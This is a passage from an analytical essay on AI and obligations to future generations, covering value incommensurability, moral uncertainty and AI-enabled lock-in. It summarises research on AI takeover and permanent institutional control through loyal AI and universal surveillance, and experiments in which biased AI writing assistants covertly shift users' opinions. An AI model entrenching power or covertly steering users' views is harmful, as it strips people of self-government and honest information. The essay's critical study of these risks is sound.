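Halsband doubts that future people can rely on the concern of people now alive, and she cites an experiment by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*. They recruited 322 students in Frankfurt in the summer of 2020 and put them in pairs. After both students had earned the same number of points in a tedious task, one, the "dictator", made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points. An algorithm then learned from those choices and made a 31st choice for the pair, which also counted toward their pay.

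The 161 dictators were in five conditions, which differed in whom the algorithm's choices would affect. The last column covers only choices where one option was better for the dictator and the other for her partner.

| Condition | Whom the algorithm's choices affected | Selfish choices | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | The current pair | 70.3% | 66.0% |
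| Externality | The current pair and a later pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Offspring | Same, and each player also got half of what the later player in the same role received | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Offspring Switch | Same, with a 50% chance that the two players swapped those extra payments | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| Switch | The current pair, with a 50% chance that the two players swapped the algorithm's payments | 63.9% | 58.2% |

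Telling dictators that their choices would train an algorithm for later participants did not measurably change how often they chose selfishly. But each of the two conditions had only 34 dictators, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points in selfish choices to a rise of about 9, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

The clearest effect appeared when dictators might receive the later partner's payment instead of the later dictator's. Selfish choices fell by 14 points overall and 25 points when interests conflicted, and both results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about their own position made dictators think more impartially, much as Rawls's thought experiment is meant to.

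Self-interest could explain much of this fall. A dictator who cared only about money would never have lost by choosing the selfish option in the Offspring condition, but with the possible swap, she would have chosen it in only 80% of rounds. Klockmann and colleagues reply that dictators increased the weight they gave their partners' payoffs by more than the new incentives would explain. They add that a purely selfish dictator would choose the selfish option more often in Offspring Switch than in Switch, but the real dictators chose it less often. That second difference is much less secure, because it was not significant at the usual 5% level after the corrections.

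The design also makes it hard to draw conclusions about regard for future people. A dictator who trained the algorithm to be selfish mostly moved money from one later participant to the other and took none of it for herself. Someone who cared a lot about later participants might have had no reason to change her choices, since the later dictator would gain from them. But in a decision about AI, people now alive may gain while everyone who comes later bears the risk.

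The later participants were other people in the same experiment, and none of them owed their existence to a dictator's choice. Only a few euros were at stake. The results are useful to a company that hopes users will behave better once they learn that their behavior trains its models, because the results suggest that telling users may not be enough. We can learn very little from them about what the same students would give up for people born in 2100, and nothing about what the students ought to give up.

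## Whether the values at stake can be compared, and whether AI changes them

Discount rates and population principles determine how much weight a planner gives each future person's wellbeing, but to apply them she must first put a number on that wellbeing. This is hard if AI would make people's lives better in one way and worse in another.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes how AI developers in San Francisco talk about such a future. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that he expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't prefer this, but he thinks it is much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that people would live comfortably in such a world but would no longer decide its direction. She had been in the city for only three weeks, so her account is weak evidence of how common the view is. But she asks whether anything AI could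 give people would make up for the loss of self-government, which the calculations so far do not address.

### The small-improvement test

Imagine two futures:

- In Cures, AI has ended most diseases and people live to 110 on average, but AI systems make the laws and no election can overrule them.
- In Self-Rule, people make their own laws, but they have kept AI out of much of medicine and government, and they live to 85.

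Suppose that someone who knows everything about both futures can't say that either is better. The two may still not be equally good. Adding one month of healthy life per person to Cures would clearly improve it. If Cures and Self-Rule were equally good, the improved Cures would have to be better than Self-Rule. But someone who was torn before would probably still be torn, even though the extra month adds up to about 670 million years of life for 8 billion people. If so, neither of the original futures is better, and they are not equally good either.

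The philosopher Joseph Raz used this kind of test in 1986 to compare a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Ruth Chang later named it the small-improvement argument.

Someone could object that one future is better and we just don't know which. If a person's estimate of the value of self-government could be wrong by ten years of life, an extra month won't remove her doubt. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that only a minority of philosophers explain all such cases by ignorance. The usual counterexample is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. Wang thinks the choice would have been hard even if the student had known exactly what each option would achieve. That seems right, but it rests on intuition.

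John Broome's alternative explanation is that "better" is a vague word, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. It may likewise be neither true nor false that Cures is better. Broome's main argument relies on a principle that faces many counterexamples, but the explanation is attractive because everyone already accepts that words can be vague. It makes little difference to a government whether Raz or Broome is right, because on both accounts no further fact about AI would show which future to choose.

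### No common scale, no ranking, or on a par

Raz claims that neither option is better and that they are not equal. This is stronger than the claim that they have no common unit, and Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns against confusing the two claims. People can often rank things without a common unit. If suspending a city's elections for a month would stop a plague that would otherwise kill half the population, nearly everyone would suspend them without needing to know how many lives an election is worth.

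Chang says that without a common unit, cost-benefit analysis cannot accurately measure what people gain and lose. It might still be useful. Aristotle denied that money could measure every value, but hinted that it might measure them well enough for practical purposes.

If two options are incomparable in some respect, people can't rank them at all in that respect. Cures is better for longevity and Self-Rule is better for political freedom, so if the two are incomparable, it must be in how good they are overall. Many philosophers think that nobody could then justify choosing one over the other. Amartya Sen's less demanding rule is to choose any option that is not worse than another. This would let a government choose either Cures or Self-Rule, but not a future in which AI makes the laws and people still live only to 85.

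Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that things can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal, but it still makes sense to compare them. Her argument also applies to Cures. We can imagine a series of versions in which people live a month less each time, until they die at 60. The last version is clearly worse than Self-Rule, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks such a small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. Adding the months back one at a time must therefore keep every version comparable with Self-Rule, including the original. Since the original is not better, worse or equal, it must be on a par with Self-Rule.

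Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, suspects that Chang's argument for parity is a version of the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing them all one by one does. If "comparable" is vague in the way "heap" is, the argument's small steps prove nothing. This is a serious problem for Chang's argument, but the small-improvement argument doesn't depend on it.

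Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, people can commit to one and so create a reason to stick with it. A clarinettist who commits to music has a reason not to switch to law next year. A government that committed its country to Cures would create reasons for people who never made the commitment, including those born later.

Without some commitment, small steps can leave everyone worse off. A government might move from Self-Rule to Cures, since neither is better. Its successor might move back to a version of Self-Rule in which parliament has slightly less power than before. Neither step is to a worse option than the previous one, but the country ends up worse off than when it started.

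### Why values might lack a common measure

Raz imagines someone offering you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. He thinks that people who have real companionship refuse to put a price on it, and that this refusal is part of what makes the relationship possible. He does not say that companionship is worth more than money, because that would imply that anyone who chose money was irrational. We could say something similar about citizens who would never sell their votes.

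Chang replies that people who would never sell a friendship would gladly give up money to gain one. This suggests they rank friendship above money, at least up to some amount, rather than finding the two incomparable. The same may be true of self-government, since many people have given up wealth to win it.

Elizabeth Anderson argues that comparing the overall worth of two goods is often pointless. If a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she asks what she owes her mother and her friend rather than which relationship is worth more. A minister could likewise ask what the state owes to patients and what it owes to citizens. This question is useful, but a minister who can't meet both obligations still has to choose between them.

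Some choices don't depend on these arguments. Almost everyone would choose Self-Rule if Cures gave people only one extra day of life, or Cures if most children in Self-Rule died before they were five. Analysis can also rule out many options without a common scale. Wang describes a study that used American patient records to simulate hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. The researchers could discard any rule if another did better on some measures, such as total deaths or regional differences in access, and equally well on the rest. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers.

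### Choosing is not measuring

According to Chang, most economists doubt that incomparability matters much. They can point out that people make trade-offs between very different goods every day. Workers accept dangerous jobs for higher pay, and many migrants move to earn more in countries where they will never be able to vote.

An economist could use such choices to estimate an exchange rate between voting and years of life. Suppose a migrant gives up her vote for an extra \$10,000 a year and would pay \$100,000 for another year of healthy life. A year of life is then worth at least ten years of voting to her. The 25 extra years in Cures would be worth at least 250 years of voting, which is more than anyone would get in Self-Rule, so she should prefer Cures.

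But this method would produce an exchange rate even if none existed. Wang points out that the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose, assumes that they either prefer one of any two options or are indifferent between them. If Sartre's student had tossed a coin and gone to war, an economist would have recorded that he preferred fighting. Offering a small bonus for one option to many people who are torn would give better evidence. If the bonus reliably changed their choices, that would suggest that they do have a common scale for comparing the options.

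Choices also reflect things other than values, such as addiction, social pressure and passing fads, as Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Full-Stack Alignment*. The migrant might have left because her family was in debt. Some economists exclude choices made under addiction, and others try to work out what people would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. Edelman and colleagues object that deciding what counts as a bias requires a judgement about what is good for people. An economist could accept this and treat the judgement as one more ethical input.

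The most important difference in the AI case is scale. The migrant gives up one vote in one country and can go home, whereas in Cures everybody permanently loses every vote. We can't infer the value of self-government from the price of one vote, just as we can't infer the value of all the world's water from the price of a glass. Economists should readily accept this, because they routinely distinguish the value of a little more of something from the value of all of it.

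Their reply shows that people can make decisions without first settling the philosophical question. A government may even have to adopt an exchange rate between cures and self-government so that its agencies treat similar cases alike. But in setting that rate, it would be deciding how much self-government matters rather than discovering it.

### Choices that change the chooser

Even a reliable exchange rate between values might not last if AI changed what people care about. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people may turn to AI assistants when choosing their life goals, and that the assistants could influence "who we want to be and to become".

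The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses personal choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). A woman deciding whether to have her first child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she values. Paul argues that she therefore can't decide in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much she would like it. She can instead ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she will become.

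Critics reply that someone deciding whether to have a child could ask parents or look at surveys. Paul thinks this would replace the person's own point of view with the average of other people's. Paul's objection has less force against a government, which has to rely on averages anyway. But nobody has lived with advanced AI yet, so there are no surveys of people who have. Even with perfect surveys, the government would still have to decide whether to use people's values from before the change or after it.

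In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves. He treats these selves a little like members of a group. Each self's values get a weight, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted total.

Suppose that Ana is deciding whether to replace most of her friendships with an AI companion. She now rates life with the companion at 3 and life without it at 7. If she gets the companion, she will come to rate that life at 9. If she doesn't, her values will stay the same. Ignore her past selves, give her present self a weight of $w$, and give her later self the rest. Life without the companion then scores 7, and life with it scores

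$$3w+9(1-w)=9-6w$$

Ana should get the companion only if her present self has less than a third of the weight. Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in choosing the weights, so the method helps Ana organize her decision, but she still has to make it. The method also assumes that a 9 means the same to both selves. If the companion has only made her easier to please, her later 9 may be worth no more than a 6 is now.

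### When the later values belong to other people

A government deciding whether to release AI companions to everyone would face the same problem, except that many of the later values would belong to people not yet born. Ana can set her own weights because both selves are hers, but the government would be setting weights between different people. If it weighted everyone equally, the 8 billion people alive now would have only about 7% of the total weight against 100 billion future people, and on Ana's numbers it would release the companions.

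This rule favors whichever technology leaves people most pleased with it. A company could score well by making its AI companions kinder, or by making users care less about human friends. Both count as improvements in the weighted total if they raise the later ratings equally. Jonas would regard the lack of complaints in the second case as part of the harm.

But using only present values is no safer. Most European voters in 1800 would probably have thought that letting women vote and hold office would be a disaster. Had they been able to make their values permanent, they would have greatly wronged later generations. People in 2026 may be mistaken about something just as important.

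Ibo van de Poel, who uses sea dikes to argue that technology can embody values, has also studied how technology changes values. New values can emerge, as sustainability did in the late twentieth century. Existing values can become more or less important, and people can start to understand them differently. The contraceptive pill, for example, made it easier to have sex without having children, and helped change many people's views about sex before marriage.

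In a 2022 paper with Olya Kudina, van de Poel treats values as tools that help people deal with recurring moral problems. Technology can create problems that existing values don't solve. When machines could keep a patient breathing after all brain activity had stopped, doctors had to rethink what counted as death. On this account, a change in values can be a sensible response to new circumstances. But a product can also change people's values without solving any problem they had.

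Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes in values that people would endorse after reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They use the rejection of slavery as an example of progress that would appear in a record of preferences only as a shift in taste. Reflection is a less useful test for AI companions, because people who grew up with them would reflect using the values the companions had changed, and might well approve of the change.

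Knowing how a change in values came about would help people judge it. Opponents of slavery gave reasons that other people could examine and answer, whereas a company that adjusts its AI companions until users stop calling their friends gives none. It would also help if some communities went without the companions, so that the next generation could see both ways of life. Neither test is conclusive, since people can also argue one another into bad values.

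Van de Poel recommends designing technology so that people can adapt it when their values change. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, replies that designing for flexibility itself requires foreseeing which ethical problems will arise. Value change also makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because a technology that has changed people's values may keep them from ever noticing its problems. How much AI changes or entrenches opinions is a separate, empirical question.

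Analysts can still compare options in some cases by checking whether release is better under both present values and the values it would produce. A treatment that cured malaria and had few other effects would easily pass this test. The choice is irreducible in this sense only if the options rank differently under the two sets of values, as they do for Ana.

### Where alignment research gets its theory of value

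In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes the idea that machines could help governments decide on taxes, health care and even war. Such machines would need some model of what people value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI act according to human values, took its model of value from economics without examining it.

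Two people read and classified each of 94 papers on aligning AI to human values. The last column of the table shows how often they agreed.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximization | 87% | 84% |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 86% |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

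The findings about preferences and utility are fairly reliable, but the one about static values is not, because the readers disagreed roughly half the time. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of about 85%, but the 15 figures they list average 70%.

The sampling method also makes some of these results unsurprising. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers on training AI with human feedback and selected from later papers that cited them. One of the four has "human preferences" in its title. The results therefore describe this line of research better than they describe the whole field. The sample ends in 2024, and companies also use written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Edelman and colleagues think that vague written principles often fail in new situations and that developers have to keep patching them.

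Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Smart and colleagues, but alignment researchers could defend themselves in several ways. One of the papers in the sample says that developers don't need to solve the philosophy of human values to make an AI safe enough to avoid the worst catastrophes. This is plausible for extinction, which almost every system of values condemns, but it doesn't help developers choose between Cures and Self-Rule.

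Researchers could also say that a utility function is only a set of numbers that matches someone's ranking of options. That ranking can reflect many different goods, including what happens to other people, and researchers can update it. Smart and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that using a utility function commits researchers to the belief that values are individual, static and reducible to a single value.

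However, a utility function requires a complete ranking, in which every pair of options has a winner or is tied. An AI that maximizes such a function would therefore report a winner or a tie between Cures and Self-Rule even if there were neither. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that when values have no common measure, there are no correct weights for researchers to find.

The usual technical answer is to keep a list of every option that no other option beats on all counts. Wang objects that such a list can't separate hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and eating cake could both be on it, because each is better in some respect. Wang thinks engineers may be able to solve this problem. Edelman and colleagues would instead have AI systems represent people's reasons for valuing something as well as their rankings, but they acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

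### Acting without knowing which theory is right

A planner who doesn't know which moral theory is correct can treat her doubts like any other uncertainty. She gives each theory a credence, her estimate of how likely it is to be right, and chooses the option with the highest expected worth across the theories. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

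| Option | People now alive come first (60% credence) | Future generations dominate (40% credence) | Expected worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch now | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait 3 years | 7 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Wait 30 years | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Waiting three years comes out best, although neither theory ranks it first. But the calculation assumes that a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on the other, and nothing in either theory establishes this. If each point on the future-generations theory is worth $k$ points on the other, launching now is best when $k$ is below about 0.56, and waiting 30 years is best when $k$ is above 5.25.

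She could choose $k$ so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on both theories, which gives $k=1$. But if someone adds the option of launching with no safety measures at all, which scores 5 on the first theory and −90 on the second, the gap on the second theory grows from 10 to 100. Then $k$ falls to 0.1 and the best choice becomes launching now, even though nobody wants the added option. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalize how widely each theory's scores vary, but that result also depends on which options the planner includes.

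She could instead count lives under both theories. With $10^{14}$ future lives against 8 billion present ones, $k$ would be about 12,500. Waiting 30 years would then be best even if she gave the future-generations theory a credence of only 0.1%. She has to make another value judgement to choose between this method, in which the theory with the largest numbers determines the result, and the other, in which each theory's influence is proportional to its credence.

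Bargaining avoids the need for $k$. Bostrom and Ord have suggested a "moral parliament", in which delegates negotiate on behalf of moral theories, and each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favor a parliamentary approach for AI. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied a formal version, which compares each option with what would happen if the talks failed and selects the one with the largest product of the theories' gains, adjusted for credence. Doubling all of one theory's scores doesn't change which option is selected.

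The result now depends on what would happen if the talks failed, and somebody has to decide which fallback is fair. If developers would launch anyway, delegates for people now alive already have their best outcome and will refuse any delay. If a 30-year ban would stay in force, delegates for future generations will refuse to shorten it. If a lottery would choose which theory decides, with each theory's chance equal to its credence, the two groups of delegates could expect 6 and 4 points. Waiting three years, which scores 7 and 8, is then the only option in the table that both groups prefer to the lottery.

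Some theories don't fit either method. Jonas's prohibition on gambling with humanity provides no score, and a theory on which Cures and Self-Rule are incomparable provides no number for the difference between them. The planner would have to invent those numbers or leave the theories out.

Both methods also start from people's current credences. If people who grow up under AI rule think self-government hardly matters, they will give much less weight to theories on which it is important. A moral parliament in 2026 might reject Cures, but one held in Cures a century later might be glad an earlier generation had chosen it.

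## Whether today's AI choices will have lasting and predictable effects

In the Cures example, AI systems still make the laws a century later. If voters could remove the systems after ten years, people would be giving up much less for their longer lives. So on every view of AI development, it matters how long the effects of a choice will last and whether anyone can foresee them.

Longtermists depend most on today's AI choices having lasting and predictable effects, because they assume that people alive now can affect lives in the far future. If the effects wear off within a few decades, the size of the future stops mattering to most decisions, and people who want to avoid irreversible steps would find few of them. The question also matters to those who put people now alive first, since anyone who lived for another 1,400 years would have to live with whatever institutions AI made permanent.

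A lasting effect can guide a choice only if people can foresee it. A late train may change who is born in every later generation, but the driver can't tell whether the change will be good.

### How AI could preserve an institution for millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years, but it doesn't claim that anyone will build one.

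Finnveden and colleagues list reasons that past regimes changed or fell, and they think AI could remove all of them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. New technologies favor new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Soldiers sometimes join a rebellion instead of stopping it.

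The institution would first have to preserve its goal. A written constitution leaves gaps, but an institution could store an AI that had learned the goal in detail and restart it whenever a dispute arose. Keeping several copies of the AI would protect it against data corruption. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000.

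It would also need AI systems that pursue the goal loyally, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of this problem would be enough, because the systems would only have to be about as capable as humans, and an institution without competitors could use slow and expensive methods to check them.

Even loyal systems have to learn about the world, and learning could change their goals. The institution could reset them often, have older copies supervise newer ones, and take a majority vote on hard questions. If some idea kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could ban it, and in the extreme case stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

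Finally, nobody outside could be strong enough to overthrow it. An institution with uncontested military and economic power could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about \$10 an hour, or \$88,000 a year for each person watched. Watching everyone at that price would cost several times the world's income, but Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to make computing much cheaper and the world much richer.

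| Step | What exists now | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve the goal | Exact copying and error correction | An AI that understands a complex goal well enough to judge new cases |
| Pursue it loyally | AI systems that usually follow instructions | A reliable way to give AI a chosen goal, and AI that can do all the institution's work |
| Prevent drift | Resetting a system to an earlier version | A reliable way to read a system's goals from its internal workings |
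| Keep out challengers | Mass surveillance in some countries | An institution with uncontested power over the world |

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside challengers solid, and those about loyalty and drift less certain. But the argument about challengers is solid only once an institution already dominates the world, and they spend much less time on how likely that is. They point out that if people failed to make AI loyal but built powerful systems anyway, ordinary politics would not return, because disloyal AI could take over.

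### From ten years in power to ten thousand

William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) develops this argument. He looks for effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a large part of civilization's future, and predictably make that future better or worse.

Some of his examples concern people rather than institutions. If Stalin could have trained an AI to imitate him closely, immortal copies of him could have filled the Politburo and the police. Rulers might also design their successors. A dictatorship would not need to watch its citizens if it could create citizens who would never want to rebel. The same technology could stop moral progress in a democracy if parents used it to make sure that their children shared their values.

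It is unclear how much immortality would add. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than aging, so immortality would matter mainly if combined with loyal AI soldiers and police.

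MacAskill adds that rulers would not have to secure permanent power all at once. A government that was sure of ten years could use them to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing power in each stage. If every stage lasts ten years, its chance of staying in power for 1,000 years is about 0.003%. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, ten stages cover more than 10,000 years, and its chance of staying in power through all of them is 35%. If the risk also halves with each stage, its chance of staying in power forever is about 81%.

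This shows how a short period of control could become permanent, but not that rulers could keep doubling the time for which their control was assured. A reader of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, objected that designing new beings and letting people modify themselves would make society less stable. These technologies favor stability only if one group controls them. If many groups can use them, the objection seems right, because they would produce new kinds of people with new aims.

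MacAskill guesses, without relying on a model, that what happens this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

### Reactors, keyboards and forced labor

History offers some evidence that early choices can last without anyone trying to make them permanent. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan studied why most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water. The US Navy chose this design for its submarines in the 1950s. When a civilian market appeared, engineers had far more experience with light water than with any alternative, and each new light-water reactor added to that experience. Cowan argued that light water became dominant even though many engineers thought other designs were better.

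Economists call a process path-dependent when each adoption of a technology makes the next one more attractive, so that a small early advantage can decide the outcome. Light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power, but the lock-in was never complete, since Canada built heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones. It is also hard to know how good the alternatives would have become, because nobody built and ran them as much.

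The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard is about the same problem. Paul David argued in 1985 that typists still used this layout from the 1870s because they had learned it and manufacturers built machines for them. He cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout soon recovered the cost of retraining. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the Navy's evidence was unreliable and that Dvorak may have been involved in producing it. They preferred a 1956 government study, which found no advantage in retraining typists. Both sides agree that the layout has lasted but disagree about whether it did any harm. Future generations have little reason to object to a lasting choice if it is as good as the alternatives.

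Some economists claim to have found effects that last for centuries. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish rulers forced communities in parts of Peru and Bolivia to send men to work in silver and mercury mines. Melissa Dell (2010) compared districts on either side of this system's boundary and estimated that households on the forced-labor side now consume about 25% less. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) found that German towns that attacked Jews during the Black Death were also more violent toward Jews in the 1920s. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which fits the claim that contact with outsiders helps end old patterns.

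The economic historian Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that many such results could be statistical accidents. Neighboring places tend to be alike, so 100 neighboring districts do not provide 100 independent pieces of evidence. If wealth and some medieval custom both vary smoothly from north to south, they will look connected even if neither affected the other. Kelly examined 27 studies and replaced the historical variable with random patterns that varied smoothly across the map. These often explained modern outcomes better than the real history did. In a 2020 follow-up on 25 studies, simple checks for regional trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half and left most of the well-known results statistically insignificant.

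Defenders can reply that the better studies do more than compare distant regions. Dell compares places close to a boundary, and other researchers study people who have moved away from where their ancestors lived. Defenders can also argue that a result may be true even if it loses statistical significance. But Kelly found that studies with more careful designs did no better on his checks. The evidence for effects over several centuries is therefore suggestive but much weaker than it appears in the original papers.

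Even the results that withstand scrutiny were found by looking back. Nobody in 1573 could have predicted household consumption in 2010, and researchers who search many past events for lasting effects will find some. The historical record covers decades or centuries, so it provides little evidence about whether an institution could last a million years.

### Whether AI feeds people's opinions back to them

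AI might entrench opinions long before it could run a government. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) warns of a loop in which AI learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from the strengthened beliefs.

Their mathematical model has $N-1$ people and one AI, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person collects some evidence, tells the AI her opinion and hears its summary of everyone's opinions. She doesn't realize that the summary includes what she said earlier, so she counts her own evidence twice. Let $\lambda_1$ be how much weight the AI gives each person's opinion and $\lambda_2$ how much weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. The group becomes confident in a false answer whenever

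$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 people, lock-in happens if the weight the AI gives each person ($\lambda_1$) and the weight each person gives the AI ($\lambda_2$) are both above 0.1. This bar is higher than it looks, because the AI would be giving the 100 people together at least ten times as much weight as its own opinion. If the AI scaled down the weights it gives people so that they added up to 1, $\lambda_1$ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require $\lambda_2$ to exceed 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out conversations between people, which could correct their errors or spread them.

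People give AI's answers some weight. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. But they had little reason to care about the faces, and might defend a political opinion more stubbornly.

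Qiu and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people. Each person held an opinion on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people, and repeatedly consulted an authority that had read everyone's opinions. On every topic, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. But the same model simulated every person and the authority, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

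They also studied 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. When they looked at the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

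Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why variety fell. Users might have begun asking the new models about a narrower set of tasks without changing their opinions. A year of data also can't show that the decline is permanent.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Experiments can test directly whether AI changes opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of the participants had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the side it favored. They were also more likely to hold that view in a survey afterwards.

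A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some with autocomplete suggestions that favored it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the opinions of people shown the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. This shift was larger than the one among people who only read a list of the AI's arguments, and it occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

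The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, fracking or genetically modified organisms. Those who saw biased AI suggestions shifted their views in the direction of the bias, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias made no difference. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

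The 2026 experiments confirm the 2023 result on new topics, but four of the five original researchers took part in both studies, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. Related studies are consistent with the result. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which AI help made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. In 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, people often began judging the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then built on those suggestions. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

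Writers may also prefer the AI's version of their views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph and then edited an AI version. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in just over half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Some may have been right, since people do not always write what they mean.

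None of these writing experiments shows that the change lasts. The 2026 study measured only short-term effects, and Dolan notes that it is unclear whether they persist for weeks or months, or grow with repeated use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI also shifted people's political opinions, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for conversations with elite debaters. But participants rated their opinions right after the conversation, so these figures don't show whether the change lasts either.

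Even if the effect of a single session fades, years of daily use could keep renewing it. But if the influence depends on that renewal, a company could end much of it by changing the product. The influence would be harder to reverse if later AI systems learned from the altered opinions, as Qiu and colleagues fear. Personalized AI assistants might help. In the formal model of *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), personalization can preserve differences in how people write. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about beliefs, since an AI that repeats a person's views can still lock that person into them.

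### Why the distant effects may be impossible to foresee

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman made the best-known argument against relying on distant effects. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. The bandit could not have known that she would be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argues that we are in the same position, because nearly everything we do affects who is born later. He concludes that if the right action is the one with the best consequences, we are clueless about which action is right.

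Hilary Greaves answered part of this argument in 2016. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant than a great doctor among the woman's descendants. When unknown effects are symmetrical in this way, she thinks people can treat them as canceling out in expectation and base their decisions on the effects they can foresee.

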